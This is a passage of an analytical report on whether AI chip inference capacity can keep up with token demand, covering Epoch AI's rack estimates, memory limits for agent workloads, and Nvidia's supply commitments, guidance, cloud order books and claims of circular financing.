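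The 27,000 GB200 racks produce 10.8 billion tokens per second, at 400,000 each. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the computing speed, so 21,000 of them add 12.6 billion. Epoch AI rounds the total of 23 billion down to 20 billion. Its estimates for longer requests are much lower.

| Input and output tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Worldwide use at that ratio, output tokens per second | Capacity ÷ use |
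|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

The third column converts Exponential View's 5 billion tokens per second into output tokens, assuming that the total includes input. Epoch AI compared the full 5 billion with its figure for the racks' output capacity, and concluded that the racks could serve the whole world's tokens at the short and medium lengths but perhaps not at the longest. If only output tokens are counted on both sides, the racks could do so at all three lengths, with a wide margin.

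Epoch AI's warning about software engineers has a similar problem because it compares demand at one request length with capacity at another. Epoch AI found that the racks would struggle to meet demand if every engineer who used AI daily worked as intensively as the heaviest users and sent 128,000-token requests. But the top of the demand range, 4 billion output tokens per second, assumes 25,000 input tokens per request, and the racks can produce 6 billion per second at that length. With longer requests, the same $300 a day would buy fewer output tokens, which would lower the demand estimate.

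### Why long agent tasks run short of memory

In Epoch AI's calculation, the fortyfold drop in capacity between the shortest and longest requests comes mostly from computing rather than memory. An input 16 times as long needs 256 times as much attention work. For the longest requests, attention takes roughly 75 ms per user and the weights add 11 ms, whereas reading the longer cache throughout decode takes only about 8 ms. The calculation treats each request as new, so the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens from the beginning.

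Agents do not usually work this way. A coding agent reads some files, runs a test, reads the result and continues, and each step begins with almost the same text as the step before. SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from recorded coding sessions. In these sessions, the system reads most of each request from the cache instead of calculating it again.

If 95% of a 128,000-token input is already in the cache, prefill takes about 4 ms per user instead of 86 ms. Prefill and decode calculations together then take perhaps 12 to 16 ms at 65% efficiency. The rack must still read a 4.5-gigabyte cache for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 26 ms in total at 30% efficiency. In this case, reading memory limits the rack's speed, and faster arithmetic would not increase it.

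The cache also takes up memory. While an agent waits for a test to finish, the provider can keep its cache in HBM, move it to slower memory or delete it and recalculate it later. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, enough for the weights and about 2,900 caches of this size. Kimi's caches are unusually small because it stores keys and values in compressed form. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research report, estimates that this method makes caches up to ten times smaller, so the rack might hold only about 290 caches for a model without it.

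In an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, eight B300 chips served 512 coding sessions at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that when the caches were held only in HBM, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding shared flash storage let the same chips produce 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA stands to gain from this result, but the improvement is hard to explain unless the chips had been short of cache space.

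Chip designers have added computing speed faster than memory. According to Li and colleagues, the ratio of computing speed to memory capacity in Nvidia's GPUs rose about 34-fold between the V100 and the GB200. Meanwhile, models grew larger and took up more memory, but they used a smaller share of their weights for each token, so the number of operations per token stayed level or fell.

Extra memory can raise a rack's output by more than its specifications suggest. A GB300 rack calculates 1.5 times as fast as a GB200 rack and has about 1.5 times as much memory (HBM), but moves data no faster. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found that the GB300 rack produced up to 2.83 times as much output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to ways of arranging the model that fit in the GB300 rack's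 memory but not in the GB200's. Epoch AI's estimate counts only the GB300's faster arithmetic, so it may be too low for very large models.

### Capacity growth and demand growth

When Epoch AI made its estimate, the total computing speed of the world's accelerators was growing 3.4 times a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1 times a year. Epoch expected the slower of the two to limit growth eventually, and projected that capacity to serve a model of fixed size would grow 3.4 times a year at all three request lengths. Token counts had been growing about tenfold a year. If both rates continued, the ratio of capacity to use would shrink by a factor of 2.9 each year. A 31-fold margin would fall to about 11-fold after one year and almost disappear after three.

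That is later than the crunch Epoch AI described as likely near and possibly already under way. The usage limits and rising rental prices of early 2026 also make it hard to believe that capacity was 13 to 36 times use. Several of the assumptions behind that estimate probably make spare capacity look too large.

One factor is the size of the model. If, as Epoch AI guesses, OpenAI's gross margin is 50% and Moonshot sells at close to cost, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve as Kimi. The gap between models can be much larger. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a memory-based estimate that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That 30- to 60-fold difference is enough to turn the entire margin of spare capacity into a shortage.

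Labs also need chips for training and research, which take around 60% of their compute by the estimate Heim cited, and they need enough chips to meet demand in the busiest hours. Three adjustments, none of them extreme, would remove most of the 31-fold margin for medium-length requests. If 60% of the racks were used for training and research, the margin would fall to about 12. A model that cost 3.75 times as much to serve would reduce it to 3.3, and a daily peak twice the average would leave 1.7. With use growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the remaining margin would disappear in about six months.

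Leaving out other chips, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. The GB200 and GB300 made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the computing power that Nvidia does not, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Counting every accelerator could multiply the estimated capacity by 2.5 at most, and probably by less, because older chips are poor at serving large models. The estimate may also include some racks that were not yet running.

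The tenfold growth in tokens happened while prices were falling. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been. Use would have grown more slowly at constant prices, and more slowly still in a shortage, because prices would rise.

More recent demand figures make a bigger difference than any of this. Tokens on Google's API were growing at about 3.8 times a year in the third quarter of 2026, barely faster than the growth Epoch AI projects for capacity. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI was growing at 2.6 times a year in October, although their token sales probably grew faster because prices were falling. If total use now grows less than 3.4 times a year, the margin widens.

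### The Inference Performance Index

The May estimate covered two types of chip and one model. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed a more general measure in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. The Inference Performance Index rates each chip by the agent work it could do and expresses the result in GB300s. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 by this measure. Its 8-bit computing speed is only 2.5 times that of an H100.

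Part of the gain comes from how the chips are connected in a rack. The GB300 and the B300 use the same silicon, but the Index gives each GB300 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300. In a GB300 rack, 72 chips can exchange data directly at high speed, while B300s are typically connected in groups of eight. A large model spread over 72 chips takes up less of each chip's memory, which leaves more room for caches and lets the chips serve more users each time they read the model's weights.

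In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the Index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agent work had grown by a factor of 4.6, while its 8-bit computing power had grown by a factor of 2.6. The gap can be much wider for a single company that replaces its old chips or adds new ones. For example, a cloud company with 1,000 H100s that buys 400 GB300s doubles its computing power to the equivalent of 2,000 H100s, but its capacity for agent work rises elevenfold, to the equivalent of 11,000. The worldwide gap was smaller, presumably because many Blackwell chips were already in use when the year began.

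Under Epoch AI's May rule, in which computing speed sets the long-run pace, capacity would have grown only 2.6 times. Growth of 4.6 times is still slower than the tenfold growth in tokens, but the margin shrinks by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. It is also faster than the growth in demand implied by more recent estimates.

It is less clear that the 4.6 can last. Some of it comes from the move from groups of eight chips to racks of 72, which adds less to growth once most installed chips are in racks. After that, the gains have to come from new generations of chips. Nvidia began selling Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in 2026. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia gets up to 30 times the output per megawatt from a rack of the new chips as from a GB300 rack.

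The "up to" matters because a chip's total output depends on how fast it must answer each user. In one benchmark reported by Nexithon Technologies, a Vera Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, the same type of system produced 161 tokens per second for each but only 804 in total, about a sixtieth as much. Nvidia measured its 30-fold gain at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which older hardware can serve very few people. At the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumed, the advantage would probably be much smaller.

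Other tests also show a large gap between old and new chips, though its size varies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures how many coding agents a system can serve before it misses targets for speed and waiting time. Nvidia's result was 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That ratio of 41 is higher than the Index's ratio for the GB300 over the H100, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100. A pass-or-fail target exaggerates differences when the older chip only just meets it. The gap also depends on the model being run. Nvidia puts the GB300's advantage over the H200 at up to 15 times per megawatt for a model with 1.6 trillion weights and up to 80 times for one with 2.8 trillion.

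In late 2026 a B300 cost only about four times as much per hour to rent as an H100, although the Index implies that it could do about 13 times as much agent work. Many H100 renters probably train models or run small ones, and for that work the B300's advantage is closer to the ratio of computing speeds. For the same reason, the 4.6 figure describes only capacity to serve large models to agents, and H100e remains the better unit for training.

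### Whether cheaper serving saves chips

Better software can raise output without any new chips. The AI company doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how it rewrote the software that serves one DeepSeek model and got three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, from the same B200s. The effect of such gains on chip orders depends on what happens to use:

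*chips needed = tokens served × chip time per token*

If software cuts the chip time per token to a third and customers use twice as many tokens, the provider needs a third fewer chips. If they use four times as many, it needs a third more. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

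The evidence that greater efficiency can reduce the number of chips needed comes mainly from tests with a fixed workload, so it doesn't show whether the workload would grow in response. In simulations by Li and colleagues, four GPUs with a large pool of shared memory matched or beat eight ordinary H200s. WEKA's 3.7-fold gain would let a provider serve the same sessions with about a quarter of the accelerators.

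Stewart cites research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson which found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. If customers had kept buying the same quantity at the same level of performance, labs would have needed far less compute each year. Instead, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

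Customers moved to better models, which cost more to run, and gave them longer tasks. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, each unit of performance is getting cheaper, but costs still rise because models are larger, they reason for longer before answering, and agents take 20 to 100 turns per task. Koparkar cites OpenRouter data in which agent work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

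None of this proves that lower costs caused the growth. Models became more capable over the same period, so people would have used them more even at constant prices, and the labs' spending includes training. A large price cut on an unchanged model would be a cleaner test. The closest example is OpenAI's third quarter, when the company cut prices aggressively and revenue still rose by nearly 50%, but its products were also changing.

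Researchers inside the labs presumably do not pay for their own AI use, so it is limited by how much compute the company gives them rather than by price. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. Faster software would let these researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and OpenAI might use all of the freed compute this way.

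The effect of software improvements on chip orders also depends on demand. A provider that is turning requests away, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, can use any capacity it frees to serve them, so its chip orders need not fall. A provider whose sales have stopped growing has no unserved requests to fill that capacity. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, a threefold improvement in its software would leave it with idle chips or a reason to order fewer.

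Some efficiency gains also change which parts the industry needs. In WEKA's test, flash storage took over some of HBM's work, so a provider that used the same setup could serve more agents per accelerator but would have to buy more flash.

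## Company accounts: what order books and purchase commitments show

A chip designer has to order parts without knowing how fast AI use or efficiency will grow. Its accounts and those of its customers record these decisions as sums of money, which are more precise than token counts. But the entries vary in how binding they are, and press reports often confuse them.

### Orders, contracts, commitments, inventory and guidance

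Suppose a lab signs a contract to rent $10 billion of computing power over five years. The cloud company reports the contracted revenue it has not yet earned as remaining performance obligations. It then orders $4 billion of accelerators from a chip designer, and the designer makes purchase commitments of $1 billion for memory and packaging. The designer reports parts it has received but not yet sold as inventory, and it publishes guidance, a forecast of its own revenue. All of this rests on one lab's plans, so adding up the $10 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion would count the same demand three times.

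| Record | Does an auditor check it? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders | Usually not; companies choose what to announce | Depends on the contract; some customers can delay or cancel |
| Remaining performance obligations | Yes, in the annual accounts | Yes; accounting rules leave out periods that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty |
| Purchase commitments | Yes, in the annual accounts | Partly; the buyer can sometimes cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order |
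| Inventory | Yes, in the annual accounts | Not a promise; the company owns the goods and bears any loss |
| Revenue guidance | No | No; the company can change it at any time |

Auditors review the quarterly accounts of American companies, which is a lighter check than an audit. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so nobody has yet audited its figures for the quarters ending in April, July and October 2026. Nvidia warns in its annual report (*Form 10-K*) for the year to January 2026 that forecasts may prove wrong and that it has no general duty to update them.

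A binding contract can still fail if the customer runs out of money, and expected orders may never arrive. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" from China in the quarter to October 2025, and she blamed geopolitics and Chinese competitors, according to remarks reproduced by the blog climateerinvest (2025). Earlier that year, export restrictions on the H20 chip had cost Nvidia $4.5 billion, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. That charge covered finished inventory and purchase obligations to suppliers. The inventory came to about $1.9 billion, so the purchase obligations probably made up more than half of the loss.

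### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia's sales doubled in the year to October 2026, while its promises to suppliers rose almost eightfold.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Supply commitments | Commitments ÷ quarterly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $15.2 billion | $50.3 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $20.5 billion | $119 billion | 5.8 |
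| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $24.1 billion | $279 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $29.2 billion | $390 billion | 13.4 |

Cost of revenue is what Nvidia spent to make the goods it sold. The October figures are calculated from its published profit margins. The last column shows that the order book of a year ago would have lasted less than a year at the current rate of production, while today's would last more than three years.

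The $119 billion and $279 billion figures measure the same thing. Nvidia (2026) reports both under "supply and capacity" in its filing for the July quarter. The $390 billion figure comes from press reports, and its scope is less clear. The same filing also gives a broader total of $366 billion, which adds cloud rentals, leases, equity investments and capital expenditure to the $279 billion. If the $390 billion is a later figure for this broader total, supply commitments may hardly have grown in the autumn.

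The narrower reading of the $390 billion figure fits better. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, describes the $390 billion as supply commitments. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves $150 billion for everything else. That is close to the July figure of $143 billion for everything else except guarantees. On the broader reading, the remaining $150 billion would have to include about $118 billion of guarantees, and Nvidia's other obligations to support customers would have fallen from $56 billion to $32 billion in three months. Such a fall is possible, but nothing else suggests it happened.

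Other press figures mix categories too. In May, Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) counted inventory and prepayments, so the increase from $145 billion to $279 billion understates the growth in commitments. The figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* matches the sum of everything in the July filing, but only $108.5 billion of that is guarantees, and more than half is ordinary purchases of parts and capacity.

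In its filing, Nvidia describes the $279 billion in commitments as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities" but does not say how much is for memory. The South Korean news agency Yonhap (2026) attributes the total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a figure for memory alone, but $160 billion is exactly the increase in all supply commitments between April and July. Memory may account for most of that increase, though it can hardly account for all of it if Nvidia was also reserving more factory capacity.

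Some of the growth reflects higher prices rather than more chips. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress expected memory prices to rise further. If memory costs twice as much, the same dollar commitment buys half as many stacks. Readers therefore can't work out the number of accelerators from the value of the commitments without the contract prices, which Nvidia keeps private.

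### How commitments reveal a forecast and reserve capacity

A company loses money if it orders parts it can't sell, so its purchase commitments are stronger evidence of the sales it expects than its guidance is. Kress said in August that the commitments gave Nvidia confidence in its growth.

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Each dollar of sales would then cost it about 27.5 cents. At that rate,

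*$390 billion ÷ 0.275 ≈ $1.4 trillion of sales*

This is only a rough guide, because cost of revenue includes items other than parts and future prices may differ. But it indicates that Nvidia was planning for sales well beyond a single year. The July schedule also supports this. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that.

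Nvidia is not bound to all of these commitments. Its suppliers may buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets, and in some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust the agreements until it places a firm order. Changes can bring extra costs, which the filing does not quantify. The commitments for fiscal 2029 may therefore be more like options to buy than firm orders.

Purchase commitments can still keep parts away from competitors. Suppose memory makers can supply HBM for 10 million accelerators next year and Nvidia has contracted for enough to make 7 million. Everyone else has to share the HBM for the remaining 3 million, even if Nvidia later needs less. A rival's slow sales might then reflect a lack of memory instead of a lack of customers, and Nvidia's growth would partly come from taking a larger share of the same supply. Over several years, the contracts can also increase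 supply by giving memory makers a reason to build factories.

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's buying already leaves its rivals without enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. If that is one of Nvidia's aims, its commitments overstate what it expects to sell, because it would make some of them just to keep parts from rivals. The same article cites reports that Jensen Huang had begun to doubt the strategy was sustainable before he left as chief executive. Kress has since become interim chief executive as well as finance chief.

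### Guidance and later sales

Nvidia has a good record of forecasting revenue one quarter ahead, though its forecasts are consistently low. According to Alpha Spread, a financial data site, it forecast $54 billion for the quarter to October 2025 and $65 billion for the following quarter. Revenue was $57.0 billion and then $68.1 billion. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia forecast $108 billion and reported $115.8 billion. Revenue beat the forecast by 5% to 7% each time, although Nvidia had given a margin of only 2% either way, so the company evidently prefers to publish forecasts it can beat.

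However, a one-quarter forecast is a weak test, because most of the logic and memory for those sales was already in production when Nvidia published its guidance. The company mainly needed to know that its suppliers would deliver.

Nvidia's longer outlooks have also been too low so far. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the company had visibility of $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026. "Visibility", which is not an accounting term, can include orders, contracts still under negotiation and customers' own plans. Nvidia's data centre revenue over the seven quarters to October 2026 was about $465 billion, and one more quarter at the forecast level would bring it to about $585 billion. That total includes some early sales of older Hopper chips, which the outlook excluded, but it would probably still be above $500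 billion without them.

By August 2026 Nvidia's outlook had grown to $1 trillion over three years. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, estimated on the August call that the company's new forecast of 70% growth for fiscal 2028 implied about $200 billion more than that. Huang said Nvidia had never before given guidance a full year ahead. In November it raised the forecast to 75%, citing rising demand and more support from its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

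Nvidia also expects $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027. Added to the $293.7 billion it has already reported, that would bring revenue for the year to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would then take fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion.

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion implies that revenue per week would rise only about 4% from the October quarter, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Total revenue would rise 12% because the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. If Nvidia beats this forecast by as much as it beat the earlier ones, weekly revenue would grow roughly 10%. To reach $740 billion the following year from the forecast weekly rate, revenue would have to grow about 18% in every quarter. It grew between 18% and 20% in each of the last three, so meeting the annual outlook would require Nvidia to return to its recent pace soon and hold it. Kress expects sales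 to hyperscalers to grow faster as more Vera Rubin systems become available.

Revenue growth also exaggerates growth in physical deployment. Nvidia says its revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity was about $25 billion with Blackwell and is about $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which includes more networking and other equipment. If all of one year's sales were Blackwell and all of the next year's were Vera Rubin, a 75% rise in revenue would require only 9% more gigawatts. The actual transition will be more gradual, so the increase in gigawatts should be larger. Nvidia has also raised its prices from the first quarter of fiscal 2028. But each gigawatt of Vera Rubin does far more computing than a gigawatt of Blackwell, so computing power could grow faster than either revenue or gigawatts.

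Kress called the 70% forecast "supply-constrained" because customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of revenue. The gap between 75% and 100% growth is worth about $106 billion, but that may overstate unmet demand, because customers' forecasts are not orders and customers have reason to ask for more than they need when chips are scarce. The 75% figure is better evidence of what Nvidia thinks it can deliver than the doubling is of what customers would buy.

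### Broadcom, AMD and the cloud companies

Cloud contracts make up the largest order books in the industry. Microsoft reported $625 billion of remaining performance obligations to business customers at the end of 2025, and attributed about 45% of it to OpenAI. Oracle had reported $523 billion a month earlier. News reports put its contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion, which would be well over half of that total. Amazon's cloud business had $244 billion and Google's had $240 billion at the end of the year.

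These four order books came to about $1.6 trillion. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle alone made up roughly $580 billion, or more than a third. That is more than eleven years of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 rate of $50 billion a year. The contracts run for several years and much of the spending comes late, but the cloud companies can collect the full contracted amount only if OpenAI grows several times larger or keeps raising money from investors.

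According to Nvidia, the cloud industry's backlog exceeded $2 trillion by August 2026. Kress cited this as evidence of demand for compute, but the backlog (remaining performance obligations) also includes contracts for office software, databases and storage. It also partly reflects the same AI labs' plans. Anthropic, for example, agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and it rents from Google and Amazon as well.

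Broadcom's orders are smaller and due sooner. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in December 2025 that the company had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the next 18 months. Anthropic had placed $21 billion of these, about 29%, for systems built around Google's TPUs. Google is Broadcom's main TPU customer and an investor in Anthropic, so the two companies' orders are not independent.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of accelerators, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The shares give OpenAI a reason besides its need for compute to buy AMD's chips.

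Nvidia is harder to assess because its accounts attribute revenue to the companies it bills, not the ones that use the chips. Three unnamed direct customers accounted for 44% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. Direct customers include server assemblers as well as cloud companies, so each may buy for several users, who may also buy through other direct customers.

Nvidia divides its data centre sales for the July quarter into $49 billion from hyperscalers and $40 billion from everyone else. This split makes demand look more broadly based than it is, because some of the demand in the second group comes from the same final users as in the first. The second group includes neoclouds, which rent capacity to labs and, according to Kress, to hyperscalers supplementing their own.

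The clearest individual order is Amazon's. Nvidia announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 per quarter. Amazon, unlike OpenAI, could pay for its order from its other businesses if AI demand disappointed. Nvidia puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, up from the plan for at least 10 gigawatts that it listed in November 2025. At $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $300 billion to $480 billion. Because these figures include planned commitments, they don't show how much OpenAI has to buy.

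### The case that orders are circular

A seller's order book is weaker evidence of demand if the seller funds its customers, an arrangement critics call circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab pays it all to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of it on Nvidia chips. The $6 billion is genuine revenue in accounting terms, and at a 75% margin Nvidia earns a gross profit of $4.5 billion. But the sale isn't evidence that the lab's users will ever pay for the computing.

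Nvidia does this on a large scale. In the first half of fiscal 2027 it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, and by July it held about $94 billion of them, up from $35 billion in January. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. Rising share values added $23.7 billion to its pre-tax profit in those six months, about a sixth of the total. If the labs lost favour with investors, Nvidia could lose sales and lose money on its investments at the same time.

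Nvidia also rents back some of the capacity it sells. Under what it calls AI cloud agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia systems and Nvidia promises to pay for part of their capacity if nobody else does. These promises came to $36 billion in July. Nvidia had also signed $20 billion of data centre leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. A separate $29 billion of cloud rentals is for Nvidia's own research, although some of that money may go to companies that buy its chips.

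Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data centre campus in Ohio. It applies to parts of the lease and power payments for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, which SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build in nine phases, each with a 20-year lease. Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and the guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In its July filing, Nvidia put its maximum exposure to all guarantees at $108.5 billion, including $3.5 billion for neoclouds. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that the maximum had reached $118 billion by 25 October and that Nvidia had paid nothing.

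In exchange, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. At $40 billion per gigawatt, one generation of hardware would be worth about $170 billion to Nvidia, and the 20-year lease is long enough for several generations. Such a guarantee can bring Nvidia orders without adding to total demand, since OpenAI might otherwise have equipped the site with AMD's chips or its own.

Nvidia is also letting its customers pay later. The average time it takes to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, and customers owed it $63 billion at the end of the quarter. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, sees this as a way to fund the startups and neoclouds whose purchases were growing faster than the hyperscalers'. Kress said instead that some customers with investment-grade credit ratings had made large purchases for delivery over several quarters and received longer terms. If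 she is right, the slower collection is little evidence that Nvidia's customers are financially weak. A breakdown of what each type of customer owes would show which explanation is right.

### The case that the finance speeds up real projects

Kress acknowledged in August that some people would "call this circular financing". She answered that the labs' demand had outgrown their credit. A lab whose revenue triples in a year may have many users but no long record of profits, so landlords and lenders want a guarantee before they commit to a 20-year building. Nvidia has the cash and the credit rating to provide one. In that case, its support brings forward a project that users would eventually have paid for.

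The labs have paying users, and Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's investments are too small to explain most of its sales. If all of the $42.4 billion it spent on shares had come back as chip orders, those orders would have made up 24% of its revenue for the half-year. The true share must be lower, because labs also pay salaries and power bills, and some of the money went to companies that are not labs.

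The Ohio guarantee cannot account for sales to date either. Builders should finish the first phase in fiscal 2029, and the guarantee grows as they complete each phase. Kress said in November that it also takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that she added that Nvidia would remain selective about such deals. The guarantee matters more for future orders, including some for which Nvidia is already reserving parts.

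Outside lenders also risk their own money. Kress said that independent investors examine each neocloud project on its merits and that Nvidia does not make the loans. This safeguard is weaker because the lenders know that Nvidia will pay for part of the capacity if customers do not appear, so they have less reason to ask how many customers there will be. Nvidia is also working with six investment firms on platforms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, but it said these still depend on final agreements.

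Kress expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to contribute about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. A quarter of $740 billion is $185 billion, more than Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue of $131 billion in October. Kress's group may include other labs, and cloud companies will pay for many of the chips up front and recover the money over years. Sales on this scale still depend on lenders and investors, because the labs' current revenue could not pay for them.

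Her final argument was that the chips are "fungible", meaning that another customer can use them if one lab fails. That is a good answer to trouble at a single company. When OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, for instance, Anthropic was still paying a premium for short-term compute. But the argument offers little reassurance about a general fall in demand, because many owners would then try to rent out spare chips at once and prices would drop for all of them.

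### Data that would separate the two

Nvidia's AI cloud agreements offer a direct test of whether outside customers want the computing capacity built with its chips. Nvidia has promised to pay for capacity under these agreements, but its commitment shrinks as other customers take that capacity or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. The filing combines these two uses, so separate figures would be needed to tell them apart. If they showed outside customers quickly taking the capacity, that would show the guarantee had helped to build something people wanted. If Nvidia had to use or pay for most of it, the original chip sale would look circular. The first large test comes in fiscal 2028, when $6 billion of these commitments falls due.

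For the labs, the most useful figure would be the share of their compute bills that they pay with customers' money rather than investment from Nvidia and the cloud companies. A lab that covers the cost of serving its users but borrows to train new models has real demand for inference, even if its total orders depend on investors. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing already provides some of the figures needed for this calculation, but OpenAI, which accounts for more of the order books, publishes much less.

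Nvidia could also disclose how much of its revenue comes from companies in which it owns shares or whose debts it guarantees. If sales to these companies grew much faster than sales to other customers, that would support the claim that demand is circular. Similar growth in both groups would count against the claim, provided that Nvidia traced the chips to their final users. Otherwise, chips that a hyperscaler buys for OpenAI would be counted as sales to a customer that Nvidia does not finance.

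## Ordering theory and past chip cycles

A customer that pays with its own money can still order more chips than it needs, either to get a larger share of scarce supply or because it expects a recent jump in demand to continue. Researchers described both behaviors long before the AI boom, mostly in retail supply chains, and chip companies have lost billions of dollars by treating such orders as real demand.

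### Over-ordering in a shortage

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and shares them in proportion to orders. Two buyers need 60 units each. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one of them orders 90 while the other stays at 60, the first gets all the 60 it needs and the second gets only 40. The second buyer therefore has good reason to order 90 as well:

*each buyer's delivery = 100 × 90 ÷ (90 + 90) = 50*

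Both are back where they started, but the order book now contains orders for 180 units when only 120 are needed. A supplier that expanded to 180 would have 60 units too many.

Orders can rise above 90. A buyer whose rival orders 90 has to order 135 to get 60 units, and the rival then has to order about 203. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that proportional sharing may have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of orders that no buyer would want to change given what the others order. A buyer can then justify any order above its real need, "no matter how large", so a supplier can't estimate real demand by dividing its orders by a standard factor.

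In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) model buyers who don't know how much the supplier will produce and who lose money on units they can't sell. This risk limits how much buyers inflate their orders, but they still order more than they would if supply were unlimited. Over-ordering is one of four causes the paper gives for the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the distortion grows at each step up the supply chain. The others are forecasts that give too much weight to recent sales, orders placed in large batches, and purchases timed for low prices.

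Buyers pad their orders only when they fear a shortage, so the order book exaggerates upswings in particular. In the AI supply chain, a cloud company might pad its order for accelerators, and the chip designer might then pad its own order for memory.

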